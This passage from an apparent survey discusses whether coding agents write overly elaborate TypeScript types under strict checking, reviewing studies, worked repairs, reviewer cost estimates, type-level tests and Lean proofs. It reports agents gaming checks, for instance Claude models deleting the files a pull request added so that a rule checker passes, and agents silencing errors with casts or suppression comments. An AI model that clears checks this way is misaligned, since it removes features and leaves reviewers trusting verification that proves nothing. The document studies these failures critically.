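These findings all describe models that are now old. Lee and colleagues downloaded the dataset in October 2025, and *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that the dataset's agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents starting new TypeScript projects today face more type errors because `strict` is now the default, and they are also much better at programming.

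Later studies use newer data but answer other questions. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected pull requests until November 2025, but only from Python projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), from October, compares how agents and people test their code. No one appears to have repeated the count of TypeScript features with models from 2026.

Human code would also be harder to identify in a repeat study. Researchers recognise agents by traces such as a branch name that starts with "codex/" or a line that credits Claude as co-author. Code that someone pastes in from a model without such a trace counts as human, which is why *Testing with Coding Agents* calls its human group "primarily rather than exclusively human-authored". As more people work this way, the two groups will look more alike even if agents don't change. Pull requests from before 2022 would make a cleaner baseline, though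 the projects and the language have changed since then.

A better study would measure the types themselves. It could use the TypeScript compiler to parse each change, pick out the types that the author defined, and record at least three things about each one:

- nesting depth: how many conditional and mapped types are inside one another, and whether the type refers to itself
- length: how many names and operators the definition contains
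- reuse: how many places in the project use the type

`Partial<User>` would not appear, because its definition comes from the standard library. `Paths` would appear as a four-line recursive definition with a mapped type inside a conditional type. Reuse matters because many use sites can justify a definition that is hard to read. Good evidence of a hazard would be that agents write deeper and longer types than people do, with fewer use sites for each. If the agents' types were short, shallow and mostly from the standard library, the gap that Lee and colleagues found would be harmless.

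Researchers could also measure the compiler's work, as Křikava and colleagues did for Scala. They counted the arguments the compiler had to fill in at each call that used implicits. The median was 1, but one call in a project that explores type-level programming needed 5,695. With counts for each call, researchers can find the few extreme cases that an average hides. This method takes more effort than matching text because researchers have to build every project, and about a third of the Scala projects that Křikava and colleagues tried to compile failed.

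To find out whether strict checkers cause elaborate types, a study would also have to compare similar tasks with and without strict settings. Projects that turned on `strict` partway through their history allow this comparison. If agents began to define deeper types in those projects after the switch, and didn't in projects whose settings stayed the same, the stricter checking would be a likely cause.

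## Tests of coding models on type errors and complex types

Tests of models can show how an agent responds when the checker rejects its code, and a worked example makes their results easier to judge. Suppose an agent has written the earlier function that sets a field by name, this time for orders:

```ts
type Order = { id: number; user: { name: string } };

function setField(order: Order, key: string, value: unknown) {
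  order[key] = value;   // error TS7053 under strict
}
```

With `strict` off, this compiles. With `strict` on, the checker rejects the assignment, and the agent has to change something.

### Four repairs for one error

The shortest repair is a cast, a type assertion that turns `order` into `any`:

```ts
(order as any)[key] = value;
```

The types on `setField` don't guarantee that it is used correctly. The call `setField(order, "idd", "seven")` compiles and silently adds a field called `idd` at runtime. The function is quick to read, but a reviewer who wants to know whether it is safe has to check every call.

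A modest generic lets the checker look at the calls instead:

```ts
function setField<T, K extends keyof T>(object: T, key: K, value: T[K]) {
  object[key] = value;
}
```

Now the checker rejects "idd" as a key and "seven" as a value for `id`, but the reader has to know what `keyof` and `T[K]` mean. The function also works for nested records if the caller passes the inner one, as in `setField(order.user, "name", "Ada")`. However, if the caller passes a key variable of type `"id" | "user"`, `T[K]` is the union of both fields' types, so the checker wrongly accepts a number even when the key turns out to be "user".

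An agent might instead let callers write the whole path, using a relative of the `Paths` type:

```ts
type ValueAt<T, P extends string> =
  P extends `${infer Head}.${infer Rest}`
    ? Head extends keyof T ? ValueAt<T[Head], Rest> : never
    : P extends keyof T ? T[P] : never;

function setField<T, P extends string>(object: T, path: P, value: ValueAt<T, P>) {
  const keys = path.split(".");
  const last = keys.pop()!;
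  let target: any = object;
  for (const key of keys) target = target[key];
  target[last] = value;
}
```

To evaluate `ValueAt<Order, "user.name">`, the checker splits the text at the dot, looks up `user`, and repeats the process with `{ name: string }` and "name", which gives `string`. This checks calls with paths of any depth, but it has the same gap as the modest generic. If the path has the type `"id" | "user.name"`, the checker accepts a number even when the path is "user.name" at runtime. The body walks through the record with `any`, so the checker wouldn't report an error if the loop skipped a step. Misspelling the path as "user.nmae" produces a confusing error, because `ValueAt` gives `never` and the checker then reports an error in the value, which was correct. If `user` becomes optional, `ValueAt` gives `never` for "user.name" too, so the checker rejects a correct path.

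The last repair is a plain function for one concrete record:

```ts
function setUserName(order: Order, name: string) {
  order.user.name = name;
}
```

Here the checker verifies the body as well as the calls, and the reader doesn't need to understand any type-level features. The drawback is that each field needs its own function.

| Repair | Misspelt field | Wrong kind of value | What the reader has to work out |
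|---|---|---|---|
| Cast to `any` | accepted | accepted | every call |
| Modest generic | rejected | rejected, unless the key is a union | one signature |
| Recursive path type | rejected, with a confusing error | rejected, unless the path is a union | a recursive type and an unchecked loop |
| Plain function | rejected | rejected | one line per field |

For this record, the path type is the hardest to read and guarantees less than the plain function. It is worth using only if callers need many paths. It doesn't help if the field name arrives while the program runs, say from a web form, because the name is then a plain `string` and both the generic and the path type reject it. The type error moves to the caller, where an agent could clear it with `key as keyof Order`, which repeats the first repair in a different file.

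### What a passing check rewards

All four repairs pass the checker, so an agent that only has to clear the errors can choose the one that takes the least work. The cast changes one line and can't cause an error anywhere else. The generic changes a signature, which may break some calls. The plain function requires rewriting every call, even if the project has forty of them.

On this reasoning, strict checking alone should push an agent towards `any` rather than elaborate types. That can change if lint rules also forbid escape hatches such as `any`, assertions and suppression comments. Suppose a project has these rules and the forty calls already pass dotted paths such as "user.name". The path type then leaves every call unchanged, while the generic and the plain function both require forty edits. The agent would need a few extra run-time tests to write the loop without `any`. So elaborate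 types seem most likely where a project combines a strict checker, a ban on escape hatches and a lot of existing code that picks fields by name. In other projects, a ban may just lead the agent to use the generic.

This argument is about incentives, but agents also act on habit, instructions and the style of the surrounding code. In the pull-request data, agents added both more `any` and more kinds of type features than people did, but the data can't show which of these causes was responsible.

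An experiment with a checker for project rules, rather than types, supports part of the argument. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 rule violations, such as a data module that imported a web route, in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Three Claude models then tried to repair them, five times per pull request. In some runs, they used findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location and goal of each repair. Agents often removed a violation by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, which also removed the feature. The checker normally alerted the agent when a file had disappeared. Without that alert, deletions rose from 7 to 19 of 125 runs for the smallest model, from 2 to 29 for the middle one and from 0 to 17 for the largest.

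So the agents did delete files when the checker allowed it. The checker's findings didn't cause this behavior, because the largest model deleted files in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. When a test ruled out deletion, the agents mostly made proper repairs instead, and the repair rate was 8 to 21 percentage points lower without that test. This is some evidence against the idea that banning one shortcut just leads to bad code of another kind, although Wynter scored whether the violation was gone and the feature was still there, not how readable the repair was. Only two of the study's 30 pull requests were in TypeScript, five of the 30 had no defects, and Wynter's company sells the checker.

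### Agents that clear type errors

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) tested agents on type errors by having them add type checking to two old JavaScript systems, 81,000 lines in all, that a company used to manage its buildings. Ten agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in parallel, adding types in comments, which TypeScript can check without converting the files. They cleared all 633 initial errors in about 20 minutes, for $25, a job that had taken an experienced developer a full working day.

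The agents also left an average of 409 suppression comments, nearly two for every three errors. In the smaller system, they left 56 comments for 63 errors. They were following Pohle's rules, which forbade any change in what the programs did. After each edit, a script stripped out the types, compared the remaining JavaScript with the original, and alerted the agent to any difference. If an agent could not clear an error without changing the program's behaviour, it had to suppress the error and say whether the line was a bug for a person to look at or a valid pattern that the type system couldn't describe.

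Pohle judged that 383 of the suppressions were necessary and 26 were avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent had suppressed one bug at several use sites instead of at its source, which is more a failure to trace the cause than a preference for the easy option. Twenty-six is a small number given how easy it was to suppress an error. A suppression with a stated reason is also fairly easy to review, because the reviewer can see that the checker has proved nothing about the line and why.

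The result is a poor guide to what agents do when they have a free choice. The rules prohibited most rewrites, so the agents did not have to choose between a cast and a rewrite. Pohle also did not report how complicated the added types were. This was only the first and most lenient of three planned phases. The second turns on `noImplicitAny`, and the third turns on `strict`, which Pohle expects to need real refactoring. Running those two phases on the same code would come close to the comparison needed for the argument about incentives.

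A more recent trace shows a single type error in detail. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model, the critic, watches a coding agent and sends it notes. In one task, from the ProtonMail web client, the agent had to write a function that returns a built-in mailbox's ID unchanged and returns "custom" for any user-created label. The built-in IDs are the values of an enum, a fixed set of named constants, in which `INBOX` has the value "0".

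The agent first wrote `labelID in MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS`. In JavaScript, that tests for the name `INBOX` and not for the value "0", so the function could never recognise a built-in mailbox. The type checker has no objection to such a test, provided the enum is imported as a value. After a note from the critic, the agent tested the values instead, and this correct version produced two type errors. The agent cleared one and then wandered off to search the constants file, while the other stayed on the screen. In simplified form, the remaining error and its repair were:

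```ts
// before
const ids = Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS);
ids.includes(labelID);    // error TS2345: labelID is only a string

// after
const ids: readonly string[] = Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS);
ids.includes(labelID);    // accepted
```

The checker had inferred that `ids` holds only mailbox IDs, so it rejected code that tested whether an arbitrary string was among them. The critic proposed the wider type, a list of strings, and the agent adopted it on its next turn. Unlike a cast, this repair is safe because the checker confirms that every mailbox ID is a string. The new type is also easier to read than the one it replaced.

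A more elaborate repair, using a generic function with a return type such as `value is E[keyof E]`, would have let the type checker treat a string that passes the test as a mailbox ID. The simple repair doesn't, so the function's return statement, whose value must be a mailbox ID or "custom", probably still needs an assertion.

One trace can't show what agents usually do, and Mei and colleagues chose this one as an example of success. Its note concerns a misread error, and such notes led to edits and solutions less often than other kinds. The design also favours plain repairs, because the critic has to request the smallest correction that solves the problem. Still, the trace is a useful counterexample to the idea that a type error naturally leads to a more complicated type. The error came from a type that was too precise, and the fix was to make it less precise.

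### Enforcing types while the model writes

A program can stop a language model from making errors as it writes code, instead of reporting them after the model finishes. The model writes code in small pieces called tokens. In *constrained decoding*, a program tests each proposed token and discards it if no continuation could make the code valid. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) extended this from checking grammar to checking types. If `num` is a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`, it can't close the bracket, because `parseInt` takes text. It can continue with `.toString()`.

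The tests covered six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on short TypeScript exercises. Type errors made up about 94% of the compiler errors in the models' unconstrained code. When the models wrote or translated functions, the constraint reduced the number of programs with compiler errors by 75% on one set of exercises and 52% on another. The share of programs that worked rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms.

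The system supports only part of TypeScript, and the list is revealing:

- It covers arrays, tuples, sets, maps, optional parameters, built-in generic methods such as `map`, and type assertions, with `"hello" as any` as the example.
- It leaves out type declarations, classes, enums, literal types, most imports and generic functions that the programmer defines.

Without type declarations, a model can't write its own mapped or conditional types. Of the four repairs to `setField`, only the cast is clearly available. The system therefore allows casts but not elaborate types, and it still prevents most of the errors. On exercises like these, at least, most type errors are ordinary mistakes that can be fixed without elaborate types. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a later evaluation, calls the system the most advanced of its kind and notes that it still lacks user-defined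 types.

An example from Mündler and colleagues shows how a stricter rule can change a model's code. The model built up a list inside a callback without saying what the list contained. TypeScript inferred a list that can't contain anything and rejected the first attempt to add a number. Under the constraint, the model had to annotate the list, and it wrote `number[]`, which is correct and simple.

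The other example is a function that finds the largest divisor of a number smaller than the number itself:

```ts
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) {
      return i;
    }
  }
  return 1;   // added under the type constraint
}
```

Without the last line, the function returns nothing when the loop finds no divisor, which violates its declared return type of number. Mündler and colleagues count the added line as a correct fallback, but for n = 1, which has no smaller divisor, the function now returns a number as if it had one. The constraint forced the model to make the function return a number, and any number would have satisfied it. A reviewer might have preferred the compiler error, because it pointed to the missing case.

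### The comparison that no one has published

To test whether strict type checkers make models write overly elaborate types, researchers would have to vary the checker's strictness and examine the types the models write. No published trial appears to have done both.

*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) is the closest test. It studied translation from JavaScript to TypeScript and rechecked the same saved outputs with `strict` on. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the share of 150 translations that passed fell from 33.3% to 20.7% under the basic method, and from 46.0% to 26.7% under the study's own method, which tests code as the model writes it. Strict checking therefore produces many new errors to fix, but the models had already finished and couldn't respond to them. The comparison reports which translations passed but doesn't describe their types.

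*ChopChop* (2025), another system for constraining a model's output, offers a hint about how deeply models nest types. It analyzes types only to a depth of three to keep the analysis finite, so it simplifies the type of a function that takes a function that takes a function. *ChopChop* reports no deeper types in the programs that models wrote, but those programs were for simple tasks in a small subset of TypeScript, which gave little reason to write deeper types.

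The claim that models write overly elaborate types to satisfy the checker is therefore untested. It's a reasonable guess for projects that ban escape hatches, but less so for projects that only turn on `strict`.

A trial would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give an agent the broken `setField` in two versions of a project, one with a few calls to it and one with forty. They would run each version with `strict` off, with `strict` on, and with `strict` plus a ban on escape hatches, and record which of the four repairs the agent chose and how deeply any new type was nested. If the argument about incentives is right, most repairs under `strict` alone should be casts, and path types should appear mainly under the ban, in the version with forty calls. If path types were just as common with `strict` off, the cause would be the model's habits rather than the checker. Pohle's agents cleared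 633 errors for $25, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

### Whether models can read elaborate types

A model can help a reviewer understand elaborate types only if it can interpret them correctly. This condition applies to a common reply to complaints about such types, which is that the reviewer can ask a model to explain them.

Coding agents often struggled with complex types in August 2025, according to Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask and likes both Rust and TypeScript. *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) describes giving agents the type declarations of TanStack Router, a library that connects web addresses to an application's pages and computes the list of valid links from the type of the application's router. The agents guessed at what the types meant, sometimes badly, and when they ran into type errors they tried "all kinds of manipulations,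 none of which are helpful".

Ronacher had better results with Go, whose types can express much less. In Go, a value fits an interface if it has the right methods, and there are no conditional types. The compiler still rejects code whose types are wrong. Ronacher concludes that a model needs only a rough idea of a value's type, and that it helps if the name in the error message matches the name in the source. An error message that prints out a conditional type matches the source poorly.

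Adding type checks to the agent's loop also made results worse in Ronacher's tests. The agent got the program running first, checked the types late, and then used much of its context (the text it can take into account at once) on repeated attempts that made no progress. Checking after every edit used even more context.

A company's records from 2026 point the other way. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) follows a team that switched from Claude Opus to a GLM model on its own machines, and counts how many commits were fixes:

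| | With Opus | With local GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly TypeScript | 41.7% | 63.3% |
| Mostly Python | 48.4% | 86.8% |

Fixes became more common in both languages, but the increase in TypeScript was only slightly more than half the increase in Python. The study attributes this to TypeScript's checker, which caught some of the local model's mistakes inside the loop, before they needed a separate commit to fix them. The numbers are small (20 fixes among 48 TypeScript commits in the first period), and the two languages were probably used for different jobs in the system. The two accounts may also be compatible, because a loop that helps the model fix a simple error, such as a field that doesn't exist, can still waste a great deal of context on a message about TanStack Router's internals, which is harder to act on.

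Ronacher's post is a personal account that gives no counts or model names. Benchmarks from the same year partly support it. *TypyBench* (2025) tested models on adding types to whole Python projects. The models usually came close to the right type but handled complex nested types poorly, and the types they wrote in different places often contradicted one another.

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, tried to find out whether models work types out or recognise them from names. Their benchmark, TF-Bench, has 188 tasks from Haskell's standard library. The model sees the code of a function and the types of everything it calls, and has to give the function's own type. Each task also has a second version, in which meaningless labels replace all the names. A task in this style might look like this:

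```haskell
-- with names
filter :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> [a]
length :: [a] -> Int
count p xs = length (filter p xs)

-- without names
f1 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> [t1]
f2 :: [t1] -> T2
f3 f4 f5 = f2 (f1 f4 f5)
```

The answer to the first is `(a -> Bool) -> [a] -> Int`, which many programmers could guess from the word "count". The answer to the second is `(t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> T2`. Both take the same reasoning, but the second text contains no clue to the result, so the model has to follow the types from one function to the next.

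| | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.42% | 55.85% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81.91% | 52.66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.70% | 51.60% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 90.43% | 48.40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.85% | 33.51% |

Without names, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 64 models tested, but it still got over a third fewer answers right than it did with names. Some of the drop may be because the models could no longer rely on memory, since Haskell's standard library is old and they had very likely seen it in training. Reasoning at length before answering helped more without names. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 5 points with names and 21 without.

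None of these tasks is a type-level program. They contain ordinary generic types and constraints on them, with no type families to evaluate, so they are an easier kind of problem than `ValueAt`. The tasks are still relevant because elaborate types look a lot like the version without names. Their parameters are called `T`, `K` and `P`, and the only meaningful word is usually the name of the type.

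These scores are too old to count against current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and models have become far better at programming and formal reasoning since then. A 2026 model would very probably do much better on TF-Bench, and Ronacher's agents might no longer get lost in TanStack Router. But no one seems to have published TF-Bench scores for 2026 models, or a test of how well they evaluate mapped and conditional types. The critic in the Opera trace correctly explained the type error, including why the inferred list would not accept a plain string, but that type was much simpler than `ValueAt`.

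### Asking a model to explain the type

If a current model can read nearly any type a reviewer will meet, the argument that reviewers can ask a model to explain complex types is much stronger than it was in 2025. A reviewer who would need ten minutes to evaluate `Paths<Order>` by hand can get a summary in seconds and ask about anything still unclear.

The reviewer should worry about the kind of mistake that TF-Bench exposes, in which the model follows the name instead of the definition. "`Paths<T>` produces every path through a record" accurately describes what the type's author intended, but it is wrong about "tags.push", which the type accepts, and "tags.0", which it rejects. The reviewer probably wouldn't challenge this description, because it is what they expect to hear.

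The explanation may also come from the model that wrote the type. Mei and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which models acted as their own critics. On one hard set of programming tasks, this raised the success rate of two fairly capable models by 6.2 percentage points each, at least as much as using Claude as the critic. But on the two benchmarks where the weakest model could solve anything, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism, compared with at least 12.4 from a stronger critic's. They suggest that a weak critic shares the agent's blind spots. A capable model can apparently find some of its own mistakes, but it may still miss one in the type under review.

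They also found that a critic can help much less when its notes aren't checked. Normally, a separate step compared each of the critic's notes with the evidence before the agent received it. When they removed this step and a related one for closing notes, the critic's benefit on one benchmark fell from 7.9 points to 2.6, even though the critic was a strong model.

For types, the evidence is easy to get, because the compiler can evaluate them. An agent with access to the compiler doesn't have to work out `Paths<Order>` in its head. It can also put its explanation in a form that the compiler tests. Here is one for the version of `Order` that has a list of tags:

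```ts
const a: Paths<Order> = "user.name";

// @ts-expect-error  "tags.push" is not a path
const b: Paths<Order> = "tags.push";
```

This code doesn't compile, which shows that the explanation is wrong. The type accepts "tags.push", so the compiler reports the `@ts-expect-error` as unused. The reviewer finds the fault without having to evaluate the type, and if the lines stay in the project, they will keep testing the type when someone adds another field.

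Such examples cover only the cases that someone thought of, and "tags.push" is not an obvious one. They also don't show whether "tags.0" ought to be a path, which depends on what the lookup function is for. A reviewer can decide that, with or without the model's help, but only after noticing that the type already accepts or rejects it.

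## Where a stronger type stops helping the reviewer

A type helps a reviewer when it takes less time to understand than it saves in checking across all its use sites. If a type takes ten minutes to understand and saves one minute of checking at each use site, it saves the reviewer time only when the code has more than ten use sites.

These numbers are illustrative, since no study has measured r or s for elaborate types, but the calculation shows what the answer depends on. One factor is the number of readers, because each of them has to study the type. If three reviewers do so, they spend 30 minutes in total, and the type needs 30 uses to save that much time.

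A fair comparison also includes the next simplest type, since hardly anyone would choose between an elaborate type and no type at all. Suppose a handwritten union takes half a minute to read and saves 0.8 minutes per use, because it catches most of the same mistakes. The elaborate type then takes 9.5 minutes longer to read and saves only 0.2 minutes more per use, so it doesn't save more time overall than the union until the 48th use.

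Serious errors strengthen the case for the type. If one call in 200 would contain a mistake that reviewers miss, and each such mistake takes eight hours to repair, preventing these mistakes saves another 2.4 minutes per use on average. The ten-minute type now makes up for the time it takes after three uses. This calculation puts numbers on de Cotret's argument about irreversible errors, and it holds only if the type prevents the mistake.

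### Four types compared

The same calculation gives very different results for four types that a model might write or import. The minutes and numbers of uses are again invented.

| | Minutes to read | Minutes saved per use | Uses | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of named states | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Distinct type for customer IDs | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |
| Recursive path type, used once | 10 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
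| Same path type, from a popular library | 1 | 1 | 20 | 19 |

The `UserRequest` union has loading, failed and success states. Without a union, a programmer might write `{ loading: boolean; code?: number; user?: User }`. Here `loading` can be true or false, and the other two fields can each be present or absent. That makes eight combinations, of which only three mean anything. A reviewer would have to check at each use site what happens to a request that has both an error code and a user. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Type Design* recommends types that can represent only valid states, and in this case the better type is also easy to read and helps the reviewer from its first use.

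A distinct type for customer IDs takes a small trick:

```ts
type CustomerId = string & { readonly kind: "customer" };
type OrderId    = string & { readonly kind: "order" };

function refund(customer: CustomerId, order: OrderId) { /* ... */ }

refund(orderId, customerId);   // error: wrong way round
```

The `kind` field exists only in the type, and at run time both IDs are ordinary text. Someone new to the technique may need a minute to understand the first line, but after that the name is enough to tell them which ID is meant. With two plain `string` parameters, the type checker would accept the swapped call, and a reviewer would have to check the argument order in every call. The drawback is that the code needs a type assertion wherever an ID arrives as plain text, for instance from a web address. If the project keeps that assertion in one function, the reviewer has one place to check.

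How much this type helps depends on how easily someone could confuse the IDs. In *Hyper Typing* (azhenley, 2025), a forum thread about overly complex types, a commenter suggests asking whether a stricter type is "catching a bug that's easy to make" or just giving its author the satisfaction of precision. If a program has only one kind of ID, there is no other kind to confuse it with, so the same two lines would not help.

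For the third case, suppose a pull request adds the recursive `ValueAt` type and its only caller is `setField(order, "user.name", "Ada")`. The reviewer spends ten minutes on the definition to save one minute at the call. Writing `order.user.name = "Ada"` would have given the same check without the extra type. Anhaia describes an imaginary pull request in which a 14-line conditional type holds up a review for two days, until someone replaces it with a four-line union. Anhaia advises inlining a conditional type that has only one call site. If more callers appear later, the author can add `ValueAt` then.

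In a library, the path type is just as hard to read, but few people have to read it. type-fest, a shared collection of TypeScript types, has a recursive `Paths` type whose comments give sample results, such as "array" and "array.0" for a record with a one-item list. A user can learn what the type does from these examples in about a minute. Even if the maintainers spent a 40-hour week on the definition, 2,400 uses across all the projects that import it would make up for that time.

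Users depend on someone else having done that work, and may get little help if they want to check it. The documentation page for Valibot's *ValidPaths*, a similar type in a data validation library, explains in one sentence what the type returns. The page replaces the definition with a note that the type is "too complex to display" and a suggestion to consult the source code.

### What the compiler has checked

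On one view, reviewers don't have to read an elaborate type, because the compiler has checked it and they can trust it. A commenter in the thread azhenley started makes a similar case for libraries. If the documentation gave five examples of valid arguments, users wouldn't need to understand the types at first glance and could "just rely on them for safety and autocomplete".

That is reasonable for someone calling a mature library, where thousands of earlier users would probably have run into an obvious fault. It is much less reasonable for a type that a model wrote this morning. The compiler checks that the code fits the type, but it has no information about what the author meant the type to allow. Even a short type can go wrong in this way:

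```ts
type Account = { id: number; name: string; passwordHash: string };

// an account without its secret field
type PublicAccount = Omit<Account, "passwordhash">;

function toPublic(a: Account): PublicAccount {
  return { id: a.id, name: a.name };   // error: 'passwordHash' is missing
}
```

`Omit` is a standard type that removes fields from a record, and it accepts names that the record doesn't have. Because of the lower-case "h", it removes nothing here. The function body is what the author wanted, but the checker rejects it. A coding agent that trusts the type would clear the error by adding `passwordHash: a.passwordHash`, and the program would then pass every check and send password hashes to the public.

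A reviewer has a fair chance of spotting the wrong letter, because the definition is one line long and the comment above it explains the purpose. The same mistake would be much harder to find inside a recursive type with two conditionals. The compiler's approval is therefore least reassuring for elaborate types, because a reviewer can most easily miss a difference between what they mean and what was intended.

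The compiler may not have checked that the code matches its declared type. Anhaia describes a function that returns the content of a web response for a "get" request and only its status for a "post". The return type is a conditional type, so each call gets the right type. But TypeScript can't connect the `if` in the function to the branch in the type, so both `return` lines need a type assertion. If a model swapped the two results, the code would still compile, and every call would get a precise but wrong type. The reviewer therefore has to read the body as carefully as if the function returned `any`.

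### Type-level tests

A reviewer can often avoid reading the definition by checking examples of what it produces. A type-level test is an assertion that a type evaluates to an expected result, and the type checker runs it:

```ts
type Order = { id: number; user: { name: string } };

type Test = Assert<Equal<Paths<Order>, "id" | "user" | "user.name">>;
```

`Equal` evaluates to `true` or `false`, and `Assert` is a generic type that accepts only `true`, so a wrong result causes a type error on that line. A reviewer can compare the record with the three strings in well under a minute. In the calculation, this test replaces most of the ten minutes of reading, so the type may be worthwhile after two or three uses.

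This test lists the complete result, unlike the single-string examples a model might offer as an explanation. If someone adds the `tags` field to `Order`, the union grows and the test fails. An agent may then paste the new union into the test, but a reviewer can see "tags.push" as plain text in the pull request. This only works if the test uses the project's real `Order`, because a test with its own small sample record would keep passing.

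Library authors already work this way. In *eager.test-d.ts*, a test file for the path type of a form library, each test has a sentence above it, such as "it should evaluate to never for an empty object". Someone could learn the intended behaviour from those sentences without opening the definition. Vitest, a popular test runner, includes the same kind of check and counts any type error in a test file as a failed test (*Testing Types*). The library behind Vitest's version, expect-type, is mainly meant to catch types that become too permissive as a project changes, which is what happened to `Paths`.

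The tests can also miss faults, sometimes because of the testing tools. 2ality's *Testing types in TypeScript* (2025) shows how hard it is to write `Equal`. The obvious approach, which checks whether each type is assignable to the other and uses square brackets to prevent distribution, also succeeds when either type is `any`. If a fault turned `Paths<Order>` into `any`, the assertion above would still succeed, although the type no longer checked anything. The version that works compares two generic functions that contain conditional types, and it relies on how the compiler compares such types internally. Most reviewers couldn't verify it, which is tolerable only because a shared package defines it once for everyone, as with any other library type.

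Tests that expect an error are weaker. As 2ality points out, `@ts-expect-error` confirms that the next line has an error but not which one:

```ts
// @ts-expect-error  "tags.push" is not a path
const b: Pahts<Order> = "tags.push";
```

This test passes because `Pahts` doesn't exist. The reviewer sees a passing test and a comment that describes the right behaviour, but `Paths` may still accept "tags.push".

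Tools can fail on very deep types. An example in the expect-type documentation compares two types, each a function that returns a function, four levels deep. One ends in 1 and the other in 2, yet one of the library's comparison modes accepts them as equal because the compiler stops checking. The library's stricter mode catches the difference but wrongly rejects some types that are equivalent. According to the documentation, a user whose type has both problems is "out of luck". Such types are presumably also the hardest for a reviewer to read.

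Finally, examples cover only the inputs that someone chose. An issue listed on Polar, a site for funding open-source work, describes a record with a field `a` that contains `b`, and another field named "a.b". A dotted path can't distinguish the two, and neither can the path type. Few people would think to test this case. The person who reported the bug calls it theoretical, with little real-world impact. That is probably true of many inputs that examples miss, though not of a list of tags.

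### A short type and 17 million lines of proof

Lean is a language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and it takes the separation between a type and the code behind it to an extreme. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is a term, or piece of code, that has this type:

```lean
theorem small : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the type, just as `number` is in `const n: number = 7`. The part after `:=` is the proof. If the checker accepts that `rfl` has the type `2 + 2 = 4`, the theorem is true. Someone who trusts the checker doesn't need to know what `rfl` means.

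On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could review. With slightly different punctuation and some comments, its type is this:

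```lean
∀ s : ℂ,                            -- for every complex number s,
  riemannZeta s = 0 →               -- if s is a zero of the zeta function
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- and is not -2, -4, -6, ...
  s ≠ 1 →                           -- and is not 1,
  s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then its real part is 1/2
```

Lean's users certified the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. The users put this statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly this type. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

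*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found this year in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of a proof, and in other checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness. We therefore still have to assume that the checker is correct, but people can work on justifying that assumption once and reuse the result for every theorem.

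Five days after the original release, another Anthropic employee, Luke Sernau, published a version of about 76,000 lines. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statements clause by clause, the release's own file of statements is identical in both versions. The proof had become more than 200 times shorter, but a reader who trusted the checker still had the same twenty or so lines to inspect, including related results about other functions. For this kind of review, the legibility of the type matters far more than the length of the checked code.

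Even one line can take expertise to read. Artificial Wasteland recounts that the first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis lacked the condition `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless. Two mathematicians noticed the problem by thinking about the statement. No checker had reported an error, because a false statement is still a valid type.

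A mistake can also hide in the definitions under a statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives several cases from recent AI-generated work:

- A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain.
- The classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has now proved in Lean, rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones carefully.
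- Of 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume so.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to review because Mathlib already had the definitions and people had checked them. `Partial<User>` is easy to review for the same reason. If the Riemann hypothesis statement had relied on thousands of new definitions by Claude, certifying it within a day would have been much harder.

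Xena adds that the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that a system managed to prove it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to TypeScript, because faults like the one in `Paths` make a type too permissive. Code then fits the type more easily, so a successful check is no evidence that the type is right.

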